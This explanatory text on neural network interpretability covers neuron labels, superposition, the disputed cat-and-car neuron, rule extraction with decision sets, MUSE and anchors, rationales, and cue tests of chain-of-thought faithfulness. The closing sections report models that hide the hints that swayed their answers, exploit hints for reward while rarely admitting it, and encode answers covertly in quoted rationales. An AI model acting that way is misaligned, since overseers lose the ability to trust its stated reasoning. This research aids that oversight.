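The divergence is 0 if nothing changed. In one case, the model kept only six neurons, plus four that are always active, across six layers, and the median divergence was 0.053. For comparison, with only two possible tokens, the divergence would be about 0.05 if the likelier one's probability fell from 90% to 78%. So ten neurons were nearly enough for that behaviour. Many other prompts remained unexplained, either because the search missed the right group or because no small group produces the behaviour.

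### Pictures unrelated to normal behaviour

Whichever regularization method is used, activation maximization ends at an input unlike anything in the data, and the neuron's behaviour there may be unrelated to its behaviour on real inputs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues demonstrated this in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) by building networks in which activation maximization produced whatever pictures they chose, while the neurons responded to photographs as before.

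The flu neuron can be altered in the same way by adding this term to its activation:

10 × max(0, 0.5 − |fever − 0.5| − |cough − 0.5|)

The bars mean the size of a number without its sign. For all four patients the term is zero, because each symptom is 0.5 away from the middle and 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 is negative, so each patient's activation is unchanged. But a search that starts at fever 0.3 and cough 0.4 used to end at a patient with no symptoms, where the activation is 1. It now ends at 0.5 for both symptoms, where the activation is 5, so the picture would show half a fever and half a cough, which no patient at the clinic has.

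Such a term has to be added deliberately, but Geirhos and colleagues found evidence that unaltered networks also process these synthetic pictures very differently from photographs. They recommend comparing how a network processes the two as a check. If a synthetic picture of a dog and photographs of dogs activate largely different neurons leading to the one being studied, the picture is weak evidence about how the network recognises dogs.

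The same caution applies to text. Tigges and colleagues used their descriptions of neurons to write passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. That is good evidence that the descriptions contain something the neurons respond to. It is weaker evidence that the descriptions are precise, because a passage that includes everything a description mentions does not show which of those things were needed to activate the neuron.

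### Meaning in a random network

The label tests so far check whether a description fits a neuron or feature, but not whether that neuron or feature reflects anything the network learned. As with heatmaps, a network with random weights gives a baseline. Sparse autoencoders can find features with good label scores even in language models with random weights, so a good score doesn't by itself show that a feature reflects something learned.

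For example, a flu neuron might have random weights of 0.7 for fever and −0.4 for cough, and a constant of 0.2. Its activations would be as follows.

| Fever | Cough | 0.2 + 0.7 × fever − 0.4 × cough | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The label "fever, especially without a cough" is accurate and would pass a test on new patients, even though the neuron was never trained. In a language model, the patterns that such labels describe may come from the text itself. Layers with random weights still tend to give similar inputs similar activations, so if certain words stand out in the text, an autoencoder can recover them from the activations.

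Some features from trained models clearly reflect learned computation, but a mean label score over thousands of features may be no higher for the trained model than for the random baseline, especially if most of the features respond to single tokens. Anyone who reports such an average should run the same procedure on a randomized copy of the model and report both numbers. A feature that depends on context, such as one that responds to a lie but not to the same sentence when it is true, is much better evidence of learning than a feature for the word "the".

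### The superposition hypothesis

A label for a polysemantic neuron will fail many of these tests because no short phrase covers everything that activates it. The superposition hypothesis is one explanation for such neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines superposition as a network's use of nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than it has neurons. This requires the features to be sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

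Three features can share two neurons, for example, if each has its own pattern of activation:

A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer reads a feature by multiplying the two activations by the numbers in that feature's pattern, adding the results and replacing a negative total with zero. When only A is present, the readings are 1 for A and 0 for B and C. When A and B are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and A and B each read about 0.5, half the reading each gives alone. When all three are present, their activations cancel and all three readings are 0. The arrangement works well if the features rarely occur together. But the first neuron responds to all three, and which features share it is arbitrary, because A, B and C could swap patterns and the network would work just as well.

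Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, so finding one does not prove that superposition is present. For example, two features with the patterns (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) fit into two neurons without interfering, but both neurons respond to both features. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three ways to get polysemantic neurons without superposition, and criticizes many researchers for treating the two ideas as the same.

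We can't work out how common superposition is from theory alone. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) analyses data made up of sparse, distinct causes, in networks whose activations can't be negative. The best code gives each cause its own neuron if there are enough neurons, and otherwise spreads each cause over many neurons. Researchers have to test which case applies to a given model, and the answer may differ between layers.

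### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, the image network also called GoogLeNet. *Zoom In* (2020), by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, presented it as responding to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, now at Goodfire, withdrew that reading on 15 October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he calls informal and a working hypothesis.

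Cammarata looked again at the images that activated the neuron and decided that their common feature was a V shape. A cat's face narrows to a point, and so does the front of a car from certain angles. The new label has passed some informal tests. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames, and round shapes lower its activation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it activates for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. A count of hits and false alarms over a large random set of images would be stronger evidence than these few examples. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

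That revision matters for anyone using the neuron, although it is still a poor cat detector, since an image that activates it may contain a cat, a car, a pool table or a flame. The new label changes the explanation of this mixture. Under superposition, cats and cars share a neuron because they rarely interfere, and looking for a further reason would be pointless. If Cammarata is right, there is a further reason, which nobody had looked for.

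Cammarata also rejects the other main piece of evidence. *Zoom In* described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread over a set of neurons for dogs, and he and Olah had interpreted this as the network storing the car feature where later neurons could recover it. He now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

In place of superposition, Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron adds meanings related to its earlier ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A problem with this idea is that people are good at finding links between unrelated things after the fact. Some of his examples avoid this problem. In his newsletter thezvi, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes one about a neuron that responded mainly to "pr" but also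 to apparently random characters in web addresses. These were in Base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters, and Cammarata found that they decoded to "pr" words, which anyone can check. For vaguer links, a fair control would be to mix meanings from different neurons and see how often judges find a connection between them.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with an improved architecture but the same training data and model size. He judged that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and reports that the smaller ones used broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated things. This conflicts with the prediction in *Complete or Sparse* that a shortage of neurons leads to spread-out codes, unless even his smallest networks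 had enough neurons for the distinctions they learned.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) gives evidence on the other side from the same network. Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers and found additional curve detectors, which filled gaps in the set that researchers had found among single neurons. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into features with clearer meanings. These results show that looking only at single neurons had missed some of the network's curve detection. They don't prove superposition, since an autoencoder can also split one broad neuron into narrower parts.

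### How many neurons have one job

Cammarata's most quoted figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model with published weights. He estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots, that about 7% have two related jobs, and that 2–4% are not yet understood.

A pole is one end of a neuron's range, either strongly positive or strongly negative. Many recent language models have neurons that multiply two numbers together:

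activation = SiLU(g) × u

Both g and u are weighted sums of the neuron's inputs, and SiLU(g) = g/(1 + e⁻ᵍ), which is close to g when g is large and close to 0 when g is very negative. If g is 3 and u is 2, the activation, SiLU(g) × u, is about 5.7. If u is −2, it is about −5.7. The neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the model's running calculation, so its positive and negative poles push the output in opposite directions. The two poles can also respond to quite different texts. The John neuron acts at its negative pole. When poles are counted separately, a neuron with one meaning at each pole counts as two clean poles rather than one neuron with two meanings.

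Cammarata says the share depends on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation must be for him to ignore it. His neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other sea voyages and to steam engines. From small samples he examined more closely, considering only strong activations, he estimates that about 97% of the neurons are not arbitrary mixtures.

Cammarata estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons have one main meaning, Hindustan Times reports, whereas his 2023 project at OpenAI interpreted 1.7% of the model's neurons. The sampling error on the 70% is only about 4 percentage points either way, but the two percentages measure different things. The 2023 project scored GPT-4's labels by how well they predicted activations, and 1.7% is the share of neurons that counted as interpretable on its most generous measure. The new figure is a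 judgement, made with newer AI tools, about whether a neuron has one main meaning. A neuron could easily count in the 70% and fail the 2023 test, because GPT-4 wrote a bad label for it or because its weak activations didn't fit. A fair comparison would require scoring new labels for the same 500 neurons by the 2023 method. Mowshowitz makes a similar objection to comparisons between the 1.7% and the 90% for Qwen3-32B, which also involve a different model.

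| Source | Model | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer language model | Median neuron's score on a 14-point rubric | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-2 XL | Neurons interpretable on the most generous automatic measure | 1.7% |
| Cammarata | GPT-2 XL | Neurons with one main meaning, in a sample of 500 | About 70% |
| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles with one main job | About 90% |
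| Tigges and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Accuracy in predicting whether a neuron activates in a passage, against random text | 95% |

### Objections and replies

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but called it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The dispute is partly over what counts as one meaning. "Do it yourself" and "iy" count as one if the neuron's history is enough to connect them. For someone who needs a usable label, they are two meanings, because the label has to predict activation without relying on that history.

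Nanda's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that even if researchers can make sense of much of what a neuron does, they may not be able to guarantee that the picture is complete. His example, in Hindustan Times, is that a neuron for pointed objects might help plan a takeover of the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* offers limited evidence on combinations of neurons. For 120 pairs of autoencoder neurons, it examined the tokens on which both neurons are active. For most pairs, these tokens were the most typical examples of both neurons. Six pairs had no describable pattern, even when the two neurons were active together 18 times as often as chance would predict.

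*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports two more criticisms from MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University, who worked with Huang on the tests of GPT-4's labels, said the essay was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. His figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because someone could know what each neuron responds to without knowing how millions of them together produce an answer.

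The essay promised a technical companion paper, which Goodfire published on 10 November 2026. It is the paper by Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata. It doesn't confirm the 90%, because it studies a different Qwen model and addresses a different question. The researchers accept that whether a neuron is monosemantic or polysemantic depends on what counts as one concept. So they traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped its activations by the role they play. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the others. They also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, which is a more modest claim than the one in the essay's title.

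This partly answers the complaint about loose definitions, because others can test a neuron's role in a circuit by intervention. It does not resolve the worry about completeness. The paper's descriptions work best for strong activations, and its 95% accuracy comes from a comparison with random text, which is the easy version of the test. In one of the paper's examples, a neuron for Colorado has a rare second role involving the word "Tornado", which a test with random passages could easily miss.

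Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, provide support from outside Goodfire. They looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, the John neuron looks polysemantic because it activates on two unrelated subjects, password cracking and the Gospels, but it contributes the same name to both.

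The disagreement may also be partly about which part of the model to examine. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in a transformer's residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to, but not in the neurons themselves. The residual stream holds more in less space, and she argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If she is right, labels for neurons could be mostly sound even though the information passing between layers is densely packed.

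Testing how well neurons chosen by their labels perform on a task may be more useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to steer a model's behaviour, with results about as good as those of trained methods.

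## Stating a model's behaviour as rules or quoted evidence

A rule states which inputs lead to which output, so a clinician can read from it which patients a network labels as sick. Neuron labels describe the network one part at a time, and even a complete and accurate set would not directly show this. A rationale is a simpler explanation that quotes the part of the input behind one particular output. Rules and rationales are both easy to read, but how accurately either describes the model depends on how it was made.

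### If-then statements

A logical explanation has the form "if A then B", where A is one or more conditions, such as "age is at least 50". AND joins conditions that must all hold, and OR joins alternatives. Researchers usually write A in disjunctive normal form, which means groups of conditions joined by AND, with OR between the groups. For example, the food rule in Tjoa and Guan's survey has the condition (rainy AND grumpy) OR calm, so it applies to a calm person on a dry day. It would not apply to that person if the condition were rainy AND (grumpy OR calm).

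Most models need several rules. In a decision list, the first rule whose condition holds gives the output. In a decision set, each rule applies independently and the order doesn't matter. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, argue that lists are harder to understand than they look. The third line of one of their lists predicts diabetes for patients aged 60 or over whose body mass index is above a threshold, but only if they don't match the first two lines. It therefore excludes anyone at risk of depression, and smokers aged 50 or over with a respiratory illness.

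In a decision set, sometimes no rule applies to a case, or several do, and the set then needs a default output or a way to break ties. This happened in 14% to 22% of cases in Lakkaraju and colleagues' experiments, and a reader may not be able to predict the model's output in those cases from the rules alone.

For the flu model, a score of 1 can count as "flu" and a score of 0 as "not flu". A decision list for it is "if fever then flu, else if cough then flu, else not flu". The second rule applies only to the patient who has a cough without a fever. In a decision set, the rule "if cough then flu" applies to both patients with a cough.

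### Rules as a model, and rules that imitate one

If a hospital used a decision set as its model, the rules would be the whole calculation, so they would be faithful by definition. However, Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) point out in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that rule sets are often less accurate than larger models on complex tasks, though they can compete on simple ones.

Even a model made of rules can leave the reader with more than one explanation for its output. *No silver bullet* requires the explanation of a single prediction to be logically correct and to contain no condition that could be removed. For the flu patient with both symptoms, "fever and cough, therefore flu" is correct, but either condition could be removed. The two equally good explanations are "fever, therefore flu" and "cough, therefore flu".

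The alternative is to keep the black box and fit rules to its outputs. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) defines this task as finding a comprehensible model that can mimic the black box. The same learning methods work, but the training labels are the black box's outputs instead of the true outcomes. If the black box misdiagnoses a patient, a good imitation gives the same wrong diagnosis.

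### Fidelity, precision, coverage and length

Some rules give an output for every case. If R(x) is the rule's output for case x and B(x) is the black box's,

fidelity = (number of cases where R(x) = B(x)) / (number of cases)

A one-way rule applies only when its condition A holds, so it needs two measures:

precision = (cases where A holds and the black box gives the stated output) / (cases where A holds)

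coverage = (cases where A holds) / (all cases)

The length of a rule is its number of conditions. Here are some rules for the flu model, measured on its four possible patients.

| Rule | Length | Fidelity | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever or cough means flu, otherwise not | 2 | 4 of 4 | – | – |
| Fever means flu, otherwise not | 1 | 3 of 4 | – | – |
| Fever means flu | 1 | – | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
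| Fever and cough together mean flu | 2 | – | 1 of 1 | 1 of 4 |
| No fever means no flu | 1 | – | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 |

The second rule differs from the third only by adding "otherwise not", which makes it wrong about the patient with only a cough. The third rule is one-way, so it doesn't apply to that patient. But people who read "fever means flu" may assume "otherwise not" and make the same mistake.

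Fidelity also depends on the cases tested. Suppose that of 100 patients at a clinic, 60 have neither symptom, 20 have only a fever, 5 have only a cough and 15 have both. "Fever means flu, otherwise not" now has a fidelity of 95%, although it is wrong about every patient with only a cough. "Nobody has flu" has a fidelity of 60%, although it doesn't describe how the model's output depends on symptoms. It is therefore useful to report fidelity for separate groups of cases and to compare it with the score for always giving the most common output.

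### Learning a decision set

Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec's method has four steps:

1. Find every combination of conditions that holds for at least 1% of the data.
2. Pair each combination with each possible class, such as each disease, to make candidate rules.
3. Define a score for any set of candidates. It rewards having few rules, short rules, little overlap between rules, at least one rule for every class, few cases that a rule covers wrongly, and many cases that at least one rule covers correctly.
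4. Search for a set with a high score by adding and removing rules.

Finding the best set of rules is usually impractical, but the search guarantees an average score at least about two-fifths as high as the best possible. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the method subtracts most of the penalties from large constants, so even an empty set of rules can score highly.

Each part of the score has a weight, and the weights can affect which rules the program keeps. Suppose a set for the flu model already contains "if fever then flu", and the program considers adding "if cough then flu". This would add one rule, one condition and an overlap on the patient with both symptoms, but it would also correctly cover one more patient. If all the weights are equal, the score falls and the program leaves the rule out, but if correct coverage has a weight of 10, the program adds it.

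Even with both rules, the set could be wrong about the healthy patient, because Lakkaraju and colleagues' default output is the most common class in the training data, which here is flu. The reward for covering every class makes the program more likely to add the rule "if no fever and no cough then not flu".

In a test on data covering about 150,000 patients and six diseases, the method produced 12 rules with an average of 3.2 conditions each. CN2, an older method that doesn't explicitly penalize length or overlap, produced 38 rules with an average of 9.8. On a measure of accuracy where guessing scores 50 and a perfect model scores 100, the short rules scored 61, CN2 scored 65 and a combination of 50 decision trees scored 64. None of these models predicted the diseases well. Another method learned a decision list of 11 rules, none of which covered two rare blood cancers.

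The search also takes a lot of computation. In *PyIDS*, Filip and Kliegr present an implementation up to several orders of magnitude faster than the original. Researchers are still studying how to balance short rules with wide coverage, for example in *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* (2026).

### Fitting rules to a black box with MUSE

*Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) adapts decision sets to imitate other models. Its method, MUSE, produces two levels of rules. The outer rules divide the cases into groups, such as people who smoke and don't exercise, and the inner rules describe what the black box does within each group. A doctor who wants to know about smoking and exercise can tell MUSE to use those features in the outer rules.

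MUSE takes a dataset and the black box's output for each case. It then looks for a rule set that disagrees rarely with the black box, covers many cases, has few conditions and overlaps little. It also tries to avoid using the same input at both levels. The number of disagreements is

Σᵢ (number of cases that satisfy rule i but for which B(x) ≠ cᵢ)

where cᵢ is the output that rule i gives. Cases that no rule covers add nothing to this total, so a set containing only "if fever then flu" has no disagreements with the flu model. That is why the score has to reward coverage as well.

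To explain a five-layer network that predicts depression, Lakkaraju and colleagues limited MUSE to 20 rules and 5 groups. It reached a fidelity of about 80% with an average of 10 conditions per rule, whereas the other methods needed at least 20 to do as well. But the rules still give a different output from the network for about one person in five, and a doctor reading them can't tell which people those are.

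### Anchors

An anchor explains a single output, like a saliency map, but in the form of a one-way rule. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, define it as a condition that almost guarantees the model's output whatever happens to the rest of the input. For the review "This movie is not bad", the anchor is the pair of words "not" and "bad". If both are present, the model nearly always predicts a positive review. The formal requirement is

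precision(A) = P(f(z) = f(x) | A holds for z) ≥ τ

where f is the model, x is the original input and z is a randomly altered copy. Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95. If several conditions meet this requirement, they prefer the one with the highest coverage.

To find an anchor, a program starts with an empty rule and adds each feature of the input in turn as a condition. For each resulting candidate rule, it generates altered copies of the input in which the condition still holds, runs the model on them and estimates the rule's precision. It uses most of these runs on the candidates whose precision is hardest to tell apart. It keeps the best 10 candidates and extends them with further conditions. A candidate qualifies as an anchor once the estimates give enough confidence that its precision is above 0.95. In Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments, each explanation took between a few seconds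 and a few minutes.

For the flu patient with both symptoms, the empty rule has a precision of only 3 out of 4. "Fever" and "cough" each have precision 2 out of 2 and coverage 2 out of 4, so the program could return either. The anchor "fever" is correct, but it doesn't show that the cough alone would also have been enough. The healthy patient needs a longer anchor, "no fever and no cough", because the model labels half of the patients without a fever as having flu.

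Anchors can show behaviour that a list of importance scores might not make obvious. One model answered questions about a photograph of a dog, and for one question the anchor was just the word "What". The model answered "dog" even when the rest of the question was about the floor. For a model that predicts whether released prisoners will be rearrested, one anchor included being male and black, and Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that the model would be unfair if used for bail decisions.

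A single anchor usually applies to few cases. Across three datasets and three types of model, average precision on new cases was between 93% and 99.7%, but average coverage was between 1.1% and 28.6%. Choosing anchors that cover different cases increases their combined coverage. Ten anchors chosen this way covered about half the cases for one model that predicted rearrests.

The precision also depends on how the program alters the input. For images, Ribeiro and colleagues laid patches of the original over a different picture, which they admit is unrealistic. For some of the resulting images, including one with a human body, the network still predicted a beagle with over 90% confidence. An anchor with a precision of 95% on such images may have a different precision on ordinary photographs.

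### Quoting the input as a reason

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) describes a model that extracts its own rationales. These consist only of words from the input, unlike free-text reasons that a model writes about itself. One network, the selector, reads the whole text and decides which words to keep. A second network, the predictor, receives only those words and predicts the output, such as a beer's rating for appearance.

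If zₜ is 1 when the selector keeps word t and 0 when it doesn't, training minimizes the average of

(prediction − true rating)² + λ₁ Σₜ zₜ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The first term makes the kept words sufficient for a good prediction, and the second keeps the selection short. The third penalises each switch between keeping and dropping words, so the selector tends to choose phrases. In the survey's beer example, the selector kept six consecutive words, "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", which required two switches, one at each end. Six separate words from the middle of the review would have required 12.

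The selector is trained without anyone marking the right words. The training program samples selections, calculates a penalty for each and makes selections with lower penalties more likely. Lei and colleagues tested the selector on 994 reviews in which people had noted what each sentence was about. When explaining appearance ratings, it kept 14% of the words, and 96% of those were in sentences about appearance, compared with 81% for a method based on attention weights. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (2019) replicated the work and found similar results, though slightly lower for appearance. *MARE* (2024) extracts rationales for several aspects of a review at once, such as appearance and smell.

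Lei and colleagues also call this percentage precision, but unlike an anchor's precision, it shows whether the selected words are where people would look for evidence. That is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. The design gives a better argument for faithfulness, because the predictor sees only the selected words. But the selector sees the other words too, and the rationale doesn't show how they influenced its choice.

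### How a selector can pass on the answer

The selector can predict the answer itself and then encode it in its choice of words. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes a simple case in which the selector keeps the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. The predictor only has to learn which position means which answer. Each rationale is short and leads to the right prediction, but it doesn't explain why the text is negative or positive.

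The same thing could happen with the flu model. Suppose a selector can pass only one symptom entry per patient to the predictor. It passes the fever entry for every patient with flu and the cough entry for the healthy one, and the predictor outputs "flu" whenever it receives a fever entry, whether the fever is present or absent. All four answers are right, but the quoted evidence for flu in the patient with only a cough is "fever: absent".

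To prevent this, *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* adds a third network, which is trained to predict the answer from the words that the selector left out. Training rewards the selector when this network predicts badly. In the flu example, the third network would soon learn that a leftover cough entry means flu, so the selector would lose its reward. The addition also improved the rationale for a negative review of a beer's appearance, from fragments such as "yellow" and "no" to "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

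The third network also changes what counts as a good rationale. For the patient with both symptoms, either the fever or the cough is enough to predict flu, but a rationale that leaves out no useful evidence has to include both. Readers therefore need to know whether a rationale is meant to be sufficient or complete.

Another check is to give the quoted words to a separate model that was trained on whole texts, and so hasn't learned any code that the selector and predictor share. If this model can't predict the answer from those words, the original predictor may be relying on such a code, although the separate model might also fail because it wasn't trained on such short texts.

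### Long rules and competing rules

Rules need conditions that people can understand, and the inputs to image and language models often don't provide them. A rule that describes a cat in terms of pixel brightness would need a huge number of conditions and could fail if the cat moved slightly. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore say that almost no interpretable rule-based system is suitable for text or images. Anchors partly avoid the problem by explaining one output at a time, in terms of words or image patches.

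Anchors can also become too long. One model predicted that a man earned more than $50,000 a year with a probability of only 0.57, and almost any change to his details would have reversed the prediction. The anchor contained nine of his twelve recorded attributes, including his age range, race and occupation. A reader could learn little from it except that the prediction was a close call, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME may be more useful in such cases. Two anchors with different outputs can also apply to the same case. Ribeiro and colleagues consider this unlikely and suggest warning the user and perhaps raising the required precision.

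Several rule sets can fit the black box equally well, which is harder to notice. Suppose every patient at a clinic has either both fever and cough or neither, and the model predicts flu only for those with both. "Fever means flu, otherwise not" and "cough means flu, otherwise not" both have 100% fidelity on these patients, but they disagree about the first patient who arrives with only one symptom. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) points out that fitting rules to a dataset guarantees a good approximation only for cases distributed like those in the dataset.

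Running the black box on invented cases partly solves this problem. Running the flu model on a patient with only a cough shows that the first rule is wrong, and running it on a patient with only a fever shows that the second is wrong. When several rule sets have similar fidelity, it is worth looking for cases where they disagree and running the black box on those.

### Rules drafted by language models

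More recent methods use language models to write the explanations. Mumuni and Mumuni review techniques for explaining models with language models and with models that process both images and text, and report that these allow high-level explanations in meaningful terms. This could make long rules shorter. A rule based on individual words might need hundreds of conditions to recognize praise for a beer's colour, but a language model can write the single condition "the reviewer likes the colour".

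A language model can draft a rule or a short program from examples of the black box's inputs and outputs. The draft needs the same fidelity test as any other rule, which means running it on other cases and comparing its outputs with the black box's. The language model can then use the mismatches to revise the draft, but the final score should come from fresh cases, as with neuron labels.

If a condition is written in ordinary language, a person or another model has to decide whether it holds. The fidelity score then depends on both the rule and the judge, so either could cause a low score. A program with exact conditions avoids this problem, but it can only use conditions that a computer can check.

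A language model may also rely on prior knowledge of the subject. Suppose it is given three of the four flu patients, all except the one with only a cough. It might draft "fever means flu, otherwise not", which fits all three and sounds medically reasonable. A human reviewer might approve the rule for the same reason, and only a test on the fourth patient would show that the rule is wrong about the model being explained.

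## Explanations a model writes about itself

A language model can write reasons for its own output as well as draft rules about another model. These self-explanations can deal with essays and photographs, for which rules work badly, and readers need no special knowledge to understand them. But the model that gave the output also wrote the reasons, so someone has to check them against its behaviour or its activations.

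### Where the words come from

Early systems learned to write explanations by training on text written by people. In 2016, Hendricks and colleagues used people's descriptions of birds to train a network to justify the species it assigned to photographs. A 2018 dataset called e-SNLI supplied people's reasons for their judgements about whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Training on such data rewards a network for writing text that resembles these descriptions and reasons, which are about the bird or the person's own judgement. The network could therefore learn to write "because it has a red eye" without using the eye to identify the species.

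Large language models can give reasons for their answers without being shown examples for the task. If a user asks for reasons after the model has answered, the model continues a text that already contains the answer, so it can write any reasons that fit that answer. The model can also write its reasoning before the answer, which researchers call a chain of thought, or CoT. Companies now use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others, to train "reasoning models" that write long chains of thought.

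Reasoning written beforehand can at least affect the answer, because the model takes its own earlier words as input when it produces later ones. But the input also includes the question, and the model's layers can calculate an answer directly from that, regardless of the reasoning. A model that diagnoses flu might write that fever is the classic sign, which is medically sensible, but it doesn't write this by comparing the sentence with the calculation behind the diagnosis. *From Plausible to Actionable* adds that models may give coherent but misleading reasons because they tend to agree with users, make things up or have biases.

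Many researchers treat written reasoning as an explanation anyway. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also described them as a way to make models interpretable. Among the medical papers, 16 of 42 did.

### Adding a cue

The cue test checks whether an explanation leaves out something that changed the answer. It has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
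2. Ask again with a hint that favours a wrong option, such as a professor's opinion.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changed to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the explanation in each of these cases acknowledges the hint.

acknowledgement rate = (changed answers whose explanation acknowledges the hint) / (answers changed to the hinted option)

In an example with invented counts, a model answers 200 four-option questions correctly without a hint. When given a hint that points to a wrong option, it gets 64 of them wrong, choosing the hinted option 48 times and one of the other two wrong options 16 times. Its explanations acknowledge the hint in 30 of the 48 cases, a rate of 62.5%.

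Some of those 48 changes may have nothing to do with the hint, because a model can give different answers to the same question. The model chose each of the other two wrong options about 8 times, so perhaps 8 of the 48 changes also happened by chance. An explanation that didn't mention the hint would be correct in those cases. If none of the 8 mentioned it, the rate for answers that the hint changed is 30 out of 40, or 75%.

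Asking each question many times is better. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) attributes the hint to a professor, a friend or a dog, and collects 200 or 500 answers per question with each hint and with no hint. If a model chose an option 30% of the time without a hint and 50% of the time with one, the hint would account for about 20 of every 50 hinted answers that chose that option, but there would be no way to tell which 20.

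### What cue tests have found

One way to test a model's written reasoning is to add a hint to the question and check whether the reasoning mentions it when the hint changes the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this test to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that features such as an expert's suggested answer could sway a model without appearing in its reasoning. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Models that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

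Young repeated the test on 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions and the same six categories of hint, worded more explicitly. One hint moved the wrong option to the top of the list and rarely changed an answer. The other five changed 10,276 answers, and Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found an acknowledgement of the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and had little to do with model size.

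A second judging method searched for telltale phrases, such as "the professor said", and passed unclear cases to three other models. It gave quite different results.

| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this option in an earlier conversation" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
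| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The largest gap is for the professor's opinion. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, while the phrase search counted any mention of it. Reasoning that mentioned the professor and then claimed to reach the same answer independently would count as an acknowledgement only in the phrase search. An acknowledgement rate therefore means little without the judge's instructions. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that clearer hints, a more generous judge and updates to the model may all have contributed.

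Many reasoning models produce a chain of thought and then a separate answer for the user, and people who see only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young concludes that models suppress the acknowledgement, but final answers may also leave out the hint just because they are short.

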